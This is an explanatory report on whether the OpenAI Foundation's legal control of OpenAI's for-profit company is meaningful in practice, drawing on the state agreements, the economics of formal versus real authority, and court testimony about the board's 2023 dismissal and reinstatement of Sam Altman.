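# Whether nonprofit control of OpenAI remains meaningful in practice

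## What is the OpenAI Foundation, and what powers does it hold over the company?

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation that appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells ChatGPT and OpenAI's other AI models. The Foundation and the company share a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. The company was worth $852 billion in June 2026, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, and had just filed that paperwork as a first step towards selling shares to the public. A charity therefore legally controls a business whose other owners expect a return, and people disagree about how much that control means in practice.

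OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which it governed, to pay for larger research and products. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending this arrangement by having a new corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to reconsider (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). By May 2025 OpenAI was assuring California that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and own a large part of it (OpenAI, 2025). The recapitalization took effect on October 28, 2025. The subsidiary became the company, and OpenAI, Inc. became the Foundation and received ordinary shares in the company.

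The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a parallel statement of no objection. These documents are the clearest public account of the Foundation's powers.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The standard form requires only this weighing, so directors may still decide in the shareholders' favour.

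Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization they serve and its purpose. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), care means learning the material facts before deciding, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. Delaware judges nonprofit directors by standards its courts developed for business directors, so the boards of the Foundation and the company face similar tests of conduct. But the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, the mission and the public, while the company's directors serve a corporation with shareholders.

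### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds and which carries the power to appoint the company's directors. This power is separate from its ordinary shares, so the company can sell new ordinary shares and reduce the Foundation's percentage without affecting its power to choose the board. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

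In February 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) described special voting rights for the nonprofit as a way to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. The stock could protect incumbent directors rather than the mission, depending on who votes it. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (Not For Private Gain, 2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers and advocates from two campaign groups, argues in a footnote that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the appointment power would chiefly strengthen those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft.

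Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors and "the power and authority", without the word "sole", to remove them. The difference reflects the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed with Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate, other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and a few at a time. The Foundation can remove directors more easily, by a vote of its own board, and it alone fills the vacancy, even when other shareholders removed the director.

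The Foundation can also give up this power, because Paragraph 2 leaves any decision to relinquish the Class N stock to its board. California gets 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, or to a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. This gives the state time to react, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

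These powers let the Foundation choose the people who run the company, but not run it directly. The clearest example is the chief executive, Sam Altman. Before the recapitalization, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss him. Under bylaws from October 2025, dismissal takes two-thirds of the company's directors who are not employees, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. This account deserves some caution because it comes from a newsletter's summary of one litigant's expert, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If it is right, a bare majority of the Foundation's board can still force a change of chief executive, but it may first have to replace some of the company's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the Foundation's board.

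### Six actions that need written approval

Paragraph 7 of the memorandum gives the Foundation a set of vetoes, which last as long as it holds Class N stock. The company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

1. amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines;
2. amend Article III of its certificate, which states the mission;
3. sell its material assets, taken as a whole, or enter a "Deemed Liquidation Event", an investors' term that usually covers a merger or takeover treated as if the company were being wound up;
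4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create or issue any other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for Class B common stock when the company authorizes more of it or issues it in an acquisition or similar deal;
6. change its certificate or bylaws in a way that would disproportionately harm the rights of the Class N holder.

The first three items protect the mission, the governance rules and the business itself. The last three stop the company from diluting the Foundation's power or writing it out of the documents. All six let the Foundation refuse decisions but not propose them, and they leave out most of what a company does, such as budgets, hiring, pricing, ordinary fundraising and contracts. For example, the Foundation would have had a say over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon only if the contract counted as a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain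 (2026) has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed it.

The vetoes have not been tested in any publicly known case. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the company had taken any of the six actions without approval, and no amendment to its certificate since the recapitalization. A public share offering could test the vetoes, because companies often rewrite their share classes and bylaws before listing. OpenAI had not confirmed that the Class N powers would remain after an offering.

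Paragraph 13 also requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access, models and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, which on paper makes this one of the strongest clauses in the document.

### The mission-only rule

The company's certificate departs from the ordinary PBC form on one subject, safety and security. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, directors must consider only the mission on these issues, and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule binds the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors that can require safeguards or halt a model's release.

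If directors of an ordinary PBC were deciding whether to postpone a model that might help people break into computer systems, they could weigh the lost revenue against the danger. OpenAI's directors could not consider the loss to shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, this rule is in Article III of the certificate, which the company cannot amend without the Foundation's written approval.

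The rule's weak point is the phrase "safety and security". Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets those words. On matters outside their scope, the company's directors weigh the mission against commercial goals rather than putting it first. Campaigners single out lobbying as an example. A company might oppose a safety law because the law would cost it money, and the text of the rule does not clearly forbid OpenAI's directors to reason that way.

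Even where the rule applies, it leaves directors a good deal of room. They cannot treat shareholders' gain as a reason in itself, but they can still give commercial reasons for a decision. A director who wants to release a model quickly can argue that revenue pays for research, or that a lead over less careful rivals serves humanity. OpenAI itself describes the mission and commercial success as advancing together.

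Another objection is to the test itself. In Fortune (2026), the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim points out that neither body's mission explicitly mentions safety, and expects that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. The present mission also lacks a phrase from OpenAI's filings for 2016 and 2017, which described a goal of advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

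Ebrahim is right about the mission sentence, but other texts also bear on what the mission requires. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* describes language in the nonprofit's certificate about safely distributing the technology. The state agreements also require the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety, as its guide to carrying out the mission. A court or an attorney general could draw on both when interpreting the mission, though neither would settle a close case.

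### What changed in 2025

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board controlled the entity that managed the for-profit business, so the nonprofit did not need a list of vetoes. Fortune (2023) reported when the board dismissed Altman that investors such as Sequoia Capital and Khosla Ventures held no actual control. The subsidiary was a limited liability company, a form that lets founders write most of the rules themselves in an operating agreement. OpenAI's agreement required directors to put the mission ahead of commercial interests on every subject. In a letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that the directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such duty unless the new certificate of incorporation imposed one. The certificate imposed that duty only on safety and security matters.

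The table draws mainly on the comparison by Not For Private Gain, with Schizer's account of the bylaws for the chief executive.

| Power | 2019 to October 2025 | Since the recapitalization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting an unsafe release | Yes | Yes, through the Committee and a contract with the company | Kept |
| Blocking a sale of the business or a change of mission | Yes, as part of general control | Yes, by refusing written approval | Kept |
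| Directing the business | Direct control of management | Appoints directors and can remove them | Narrowed |
| Mission ranks above profit | On all decisions | On safety and security only | Narrowed |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Majority of the nonprofit's board | Two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors | Lost as a direct power |
| Governing AGI | Reserved to the nonprofit | No separate right | Lost |

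The last row needs some explanation. OpenAI used to promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Together, these terms meant that OpenAI might build AGI and then decline to sell it. The Foundation now has no say over AGI beyond its safety powers and its choice of directors, and Microsoft's contract no longer excludes AGI. Not For Private Gain calls this a poignant loss, but concedes that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with a public share offering.

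In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful and like-minded project that comes close to AGI first. The company has adopted the Charter as its principles, but the promise is weaker than it used to be because it is missing from the company's certificate, where it would bind the company directly.

OpenAI and its critics describe this change differently. OpenAI says on its structure page that the nonprofit has always controlled the for-profit and still does. The campaigners call the result a significant downgrade from management-level control, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have given the nonprofit no more say than any other minority shareholder. These accounts are compatible, and how large the loss looks depends on whether the reader compares the result with the earlier control or with the December 2024 plan.

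### What outsiders can read

The state agreements, the Charter and the company's certificate are public, so anyone can use them to confirm the appointment power, the six approvals and the mission-only rule. The certificate is 30 pages long, according to Harvard Business Services' *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

The documents that define the safety veto are mostly private. Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, but the right lies in a contract between the Foundation and the company that OpenAI has not published. The Committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and only the phrase quoted in the memorandum is public. Paragraph 9 also ties the approval right to "current practice" before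 the recapitalization, so its extent depends partly on practices that nobody outside OpenAI has seen in writing. The agreement on staff and resources is also private. California's attorney general should have the contract on the approval right, because OpenAI promised to send it promptly, along with any material amendment.

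## What separates real control from nominal control, and who takes which view?

Publishing all of OpenAI's private contracts would show only who has the right to decide. A board can hold that right for years and still approve whatever its managers propose. Economists distinguish between having the right to decide and actually deciding. This distinction helps clarify the debate about the Foundation, because the two sides are often answering different questions.

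### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A superior can have the first without the second when a subordinate knows far more about the options. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but if their aims are not too far apart, the superior does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse. One of the paper's examples is a board of directors and its management.

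In their model, the board learns enough to judge for itself with probability E, and management learns which project it likes best with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite, which is worth B to it. If the board knows nothing and management does, the board accepts management's favourite, which is worth only a fraction α of B on average. The number α measures how closely the two sides' interests agree, and at α = 1 they agree completely. The board's expected payoff is

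E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost, in time and effort, of becoming informed. The middle term covers the cases in which the board decides in law and management decides in fact.

As a made-up example, suppose the board can judge one proposal in ten for itself, while managers know which option they prefer nine times in ten. The board then approves management's choice on trust 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), although it could refuse every time. This requires no laziness or corruption, since approving is the sensible choice given what the directors know.

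Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including overload and urgency. They mention company directors who take no interest in the annual report until it reaches them, then usually have to approve it because no time is left. The Foundation's directors work part-time and oversee a company that races its rivals to release models, so both conditions plausibly apply.

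Aghion and Tirole's model fits OpenAI imperfectly. Control passes through two links, from the Foundation's board to the company's board and from there to the executives. Since nearly all the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's board, the two boards can hide little from each other, and the information gap is mainly between directors and executives. The shared membership also creates a separate problem, because the model assumes a superior with her own goals, and better information doesn't help a Foundation director who has adopted the company's goals as her own.

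This implies that the Foundation has real control over a decision to the extent that the company would have decided differently if the Foundation had had no say. By this test, the Foundation exercises control when managers drop a plan because they expect a refusal, but not when the directors approve a plan and would have approved anything.

### Three kinds of control

Controlling a company can mean choosing its directors, vetoing particular acts or directing its business. The Foundation chooses the company's directors and can veto certain acts, but it stopped directing the business at the recapitalization. Each kind of control can become nominal for different reasons.

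Choosing directors is a slow, indirect form of control. It takes little technical knowledge because it means judging colleagues rather than models. But it works only if the people choosing have goals that the directors might fail to meet, and are willing to replace them. When a board appoints its own members to a second board, as the Foundation's mostly did, the people choosing and the people chosen are not independent of each other.

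A veto applies to one act at a time, and works only if its holder knows about the act and understands it. The Foundation would know about a merger that needed its approval, because a company cannot sell itself in secret. Dangerous behaviour in an unreleased model is much harder for a part-time director to see. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Committee can step in, but if it does nothing, management's decision stands. The Foundation could therefore have real control over a sale of the company and very little over a release.

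Directing the business means setting budgets, hiring and choosing what to build. Whoever does this makes the proposals, while the holder of a veto can only accept or reject them. On paper it is the fullest kind of control, and the nonprofit had it until October 2025, but it did not guarantee real authority. Helen Toner, a director until the events of November 2023, recalls learning from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she also says that the board was not getting the information it needed to do its job. Toner is a party to that dispute, but her account is close to a textbook case of formal authority without real authority.

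### The case that the check is real

OpenAI's leaders cite the company's structure as evidence that the nonprofit has control. When the recapitalization closed, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Altman described the arrangement as "nonprofit in control, public benefit corporation sits under it" in MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025). Both statements correctly describe who appoints whom, but they would still be accurate if the Foundation never refused the company anything.

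The two attorneys general claim more. Kathy Jennings of Delaware reviewed the plan for a year with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She said her aims included keeping the nonprofit in control and preventing the company's financial interests from diluting the safety mission. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that the resulting commitments "will ensure" that the mission comes first throughout OpenAI. Rob Bonta of California promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. Jennings and Bonta were defending a deal they had negotiated themselves, so their claims deserve some skepticism. But they can go to court over it, and Jennings has said publicly that her office is not shy about doing so.

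Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, makes that possibility central to his argument. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and its politics, Markov found the outcome better than expected and thought that the directors' fiduciary duty to the mission partly made up for the shared board. A dual director who puts the company's revenue first still owes the Foundation a duty to pursue the mission, and a state can enforce that duty. Not For Private Gain similarly argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if Foundation directors kept on company directors who undermined the mission, or if the Committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

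Markov's point is good because the duty covers inaction as well as action, and the critics mostly fear inaction. But in practice, the duty changes what directors do only if they expect somebody outside to learn of a breach and pursue it.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, also sees substance in the terms. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), he says the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the Committee, but that everything depends on who serves on it, how active they are and what relationship they have with OpenAI.

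Opponents of the deal have given some of the plainest accounts of the Foundation's legal power. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write on behalf of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. They warn future shareholders that the Foundation has almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and that it could sell all its ordinary shares and keep that control. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to delay the public share offering until OpenAI fully discloses such risks. Yet Orson Aguilar told CalMatters in October 2025 that the nonprofit "continues to operate under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees". The two statements are consistent because the first concerns what the Foundation may lawfully do and the second concerns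 how its directors behave.

### The case that it is largely nominal

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory", arguing that nobody could point to a case of the nonprofit imposing its values on the company. In the full statement, Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Weissman dates the problem from November 2023 and predicts that the Foundation will leave its power "dormant". Weissman expects it to act like an ordinary corporate foundation that does some good work but never opposes the business it came from. Elsewhere, Public Citizen has called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp", a term Aghion and Tirole also use for what an uninformed superior does.

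Weissman accepts that the Foundation has legal control, and the argument depends on it. Weissman describes the other shareholders as always subordinate to the Foundation's controlling interest and predicts that the Foundation will always vote its shares with management, so its unused power protects executives from shareholder pressure. That protection is incomplete, because a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a few directors at a time, although only the Foundation can fill the vacancies. On this view, formal control without real control is worse than no control, so Weissman wants the two states to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to new charities.

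The evidence behind this is mixed. Weissman cites products that OpenAI rushed out or announced, such as the video generator Sora 2 and a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. These products would show an inactive board only if the directors had ignored them. The directors may have considered them and judged, rightly or wrongly, that the mission allowed them. The claim that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of control is also out of date, because Zico Kolter, who chairs the Committee, later testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model.

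Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, takes a narrower position. Obsolete reports that Hedley saw the mission-only rule on safety and the Committee's power to halt a release as "silver linings" in the deal. Hedley has doubts about the nonprofit's power over directors, because at the time the two boards were identical apart from Kolter. In a November 2025 statement, Hedley and three others said that the power to hire and fire directors will be "effectively meaningless" if those who sit on both boards turn out to be loyal mainly to the company. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded that month, the litigator Tyler Whitmer, who also signed the statement, said that much depended on the boards. Whitmer planned to hope for the best and prepare for the worst.

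The critics have become more pessimistic after a year of experience. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called Kolter's testimony encouraging but saw early warning signs that the Foundation was not overseeing the company as closely as the state agreements intended. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published around the first anniversary, graded nonprofit control as meeting the minimum requirements "but not the intent". By then the Foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director without a seat on the company's board.

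Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) summarizes former OpenAI director Helen Toner's November 2026 interview on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. Asked whether she would vote again to dismiss Altman, Toner answered "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman can be trusted, she replied that the outlook is bad if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures, with more people and more perspectives involved in the decisions. Her argument is about design and does not place her neatly in either camp. It does weaken one reply to the critics, that the Foundation has no need to intervene because the company's leaders believe in the mission, since the structure has contributed nothing if their belief is why things go well.

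### Which claims actually conflict

| Who | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Altman | The nonprofit controls the company | Law |
| Jennings | The commitments will keep the mission first | Law, plus a forecast of behaviour |
| Markov | The duty to the mission partly offsets the shared board | Law, with an effect on behaviour if a state enforces it |
| Aguilar and Bracy | Charitable control is a risk that investors should know about | Law |
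| Weissman | The Foundation does not use its power and will not | Behaviour |
| Hedley | The shared board undermines the power over directors, while the safety powers are a gain | Both |

Taylor and Weissman can both be right, since a power can exist without being used. Hedley's and Markov's views are also compatible, since Hedley thinks the shared board weakens the appointment power and Markov says only that the duty partly makes up for that.

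The real disagreement is between Jennings and Weissman. Jennings expects the commitments to keep the mission ahead of profit on safety, while Weissman expects that the directors will never oppose the company's interests. Both predictions depend on what the directors would do if the company badly wanted something the mission ruled out.

### Why a quiet board is hard to read

Counting how often the Foundation has refused the company something is a less useful test of control than it seems. In the model above, a refusal happens only when managers bring a proposal, the board knows enough to judge it, and the two sides want different things. In the simplest version, where only two projects are worth considering and α is the chance that both sides prefer the same one, the probability of a refusal is e·E·(1 − α).

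Two hypothetical boards each face managers who bring a proposal 90 percent of the time. The first board can judge only 10 percent of proposals and disagrees with management half the time, so it refuses about 4.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5). The second can judge 90 percent of proposals and disagrees with management 5 percent of the time, so it refuses about 4 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). An outsider could hardly tell the boards apart by counting refusals, but managers get their way on trust, because the board can't judge the proposal, 81 percent of the time with the first board and 9 percent with the second.

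The count is even less useful when managers anticipate a veto. In the theoretical model, managers propose what they like best, but real managers who expect the Committee to halt an AI model can add safeguards or shelve it before the Committee meets. The record may therefore look the same whether everyone takes the veto seriously or directors never think of using it. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior who deals repeatedly with the same subordinate may also intervene rarely, building a reputation for leaving small matters alone and stepping in on large ones.

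Recent events at OpenAI can be read in the same range of ways. In late September 2026 the company said it was delaying its latest model and pausing some of the work on it because AI agents had been behaving unexpectedly. In a radio interview, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called this a good decision. The executives may have acted because they expected the Committee to insist, were worried themselves, or thought a release would embarrass them at that time. Only the first reason would be evidence of the Foundation's control.

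Kolter's testimony is similarly ambiguous. He said that nobody pushed back when the Committee used its authority, but that could be because executives accepted its right to decide or because the delays mattered little to them.

The testimony also shows that a board can be more active than it looks from outside, since the public learned of those two requests in a courtroom. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to publish so little. Outsiders can't see most of the facts that would distinguish between the two readings, such as what the directors asked before they approved a release and which plans the managers withdrew before anyone had to refuse them.

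## What happened when the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023?

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and five days later it agreed to take him back. No other known dispute has set the directors so openly against OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, so this one is the best evidence of how much power the nonprofit's legal control gives it under pressure. It is also far better documented publicly than the board's ordinary work, because Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, where witnesses testified under oath and lawyers showed the jury private messages. Musk's side picked many of the exhibits, so the record is not neutral.

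### Why the directors acted

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and that the directors spoke of "a pattern of behavior", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. One starting point was Sutskever confiding his own concerns. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about them for about a year.

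Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for supporting screenshots (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He wrote a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email. He thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them.

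Much of the memo was hearsay. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever believed what she told him without checking it. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of another executive, Jason Kwon, on an internal safety review, the DSB. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He also conceded that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed putting GPT-4 Turbo through that review. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

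Other witnesses spoke from their own experience. Murati testified that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The directors' case was therefore mainly about honesty and their ability to supervise, including what they had not been told about ChatGPT's release.

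### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

The directors told Altman of his dismissal at noon on Friday and announced it immediately. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board dismissed him because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, quit within hours. Murati had told Microsoft, by far the largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out, according to the technology news site GeekWire,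 whose reporters went through more than 200 court documents.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome but that losing them to competitors would have been worse.

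The directors stood by the dismissal on Sunday, calling it "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They replaced Murati, who had moved to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. In Microsoft (2023), Altman said that he had decided that evening to take the offer.

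More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit and join the Microsoft subsidiary, out of a staff that press reports at the time put at about 770. Murati, whose evidence had filled Sutskever's memo, signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed and later said he regretted his part in it (Fortune, 2023).

The signatures show how many people were willing to threaten to leave, but not how many thought Altman was fit for the job. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Employees also had money at stake, because they were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse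 would probably have ended the sale. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer instructed him not to say what they were worth. The testimony does not establish how much other employees were influenced by money.

### How the two sides settled

By Tuesday, November 21, the two sides were bargaining over who would sit on a new board, and Altman asked Microsoft's executives about the candidates. In the unredacted messages, which GeekWire described after Nadella's testimony, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to the investor Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

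Musk's lawyers presented these messages as proof that Microsoft influenced a charity's board without any formal role in it. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports both accounts. Former US treasury secretary Larry Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought he was "too risky". But two candidates Microsoft objected to did not get seats, and Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer.

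The old board lost the main dispute, but it still had enough bargaining power to win some conditions. Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an investigation into his own dismissal. D'Angelo, who had voted against him, stayed as a director alongside Summers and Taylor, who became chair, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman told Microsoft's executives that the proposed arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save OpenAI.

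### Where the witnesses disagree

Altman and Nadella both said that the directors gave little explanation for the dismissal. Altman called it an "incredible betrayal" and testified that he heard little beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). Nadella said he never got a specific explanation and called the board's handling "amateur city". Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen as chief executive, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

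Murati's messages complicate this account. Early on Monday she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So they had explained their case in detail to at least one senior executive, who still worked for Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati refused to stay as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and "didn't realize that she was the wind", meaning that her own support would have done most to make it legitimate. Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but described them as "completely management related", and said she had been asking him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She could hold that view and still want him to stay, and the directors may have mistaken her complaints for support for dismissing him.

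The witnesses also differ on whether the directors would have let OpenAI fail. Sutskever recalled a meeting in which executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this would be contrary to the mission. He remembered Toner answering that it could be consistent with the mission, but said his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. Murati also texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". This difference mattered because the staff's threat to quit could only work on directors who thought losing the staff was worse than keeping Altman.

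### What the law firm concluded

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to review the events, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly favoured each side.

The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that its public statement accurately described its reasons. They also found that it had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed.

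OpenAI did not publish the report, so outsiders cannot see which allegations the lawyers checked or what they concluded about each. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, which made it awkward for them to judge him. But a review designed only to clear Altman would probably not have endorsed the old board's account of its reasons. "Did not mandate removal" is also a narrow finding, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if it is not obliged to.

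The summary's finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security seems to conflict with the later testimony. Sutskever's memo covered the GPT-4 Turbo safety review, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. The two accounts are consistent if the directors saw the review as an example of dishonesty and had no particular fear about the model. But the distinction matters little for a board bound to the mission, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive cannot rely on what he tells them about safety.

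### Which powers the board had

The nonprofit's board had every legal power it needed to dismiss Altman and to keep him out.

| Power | What the board did |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | Dismissed Altman, then agreed to rehire him |
| Removing directors | Removed Altman and Brockman |
| Appointing a chief executive | Appointed Murati, then Shear |
| Refusing to take Altman back | Refused until November 21 |
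| Appointing new directors | Did so only as part of the settlement |
| Investigating before deciding | Relied on the memo and private conversations |
| Publishing its evidence | Published only a general reason |

No court or regulator overturned the dismissal, and Microsoft had no vote on it. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four remaining directors and could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman.

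The board could choose on its own who ran OpenAI, but it probably couldn't have handed the business to another company without Microsoft's agreement. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever also testified about talks on one possible way out, a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes terms that let Microsoft in effect veto a merger of the for-profit business, because it had contributed 85 percent of the investors' money at that time. A Microsoft executive testified that the same approval rights covered the 2025 recapitalization, so they were probably in force in 2023.

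### Why the dismissal failed

One possible explanation is that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but never had the real authority to make the dismissal last. In Aghion and Tirole's model, boards give way because they know too little to choose for themselves. The directors in 2023 did choose, but they could not carry out their decision because it depended on employees who could all leave for a new employer that would match their pay. If this is right, a future board that dismisses a popular chief executive will lose, however good its reasons, whenever the staff have somewhere to go and a large investor helps them get there.

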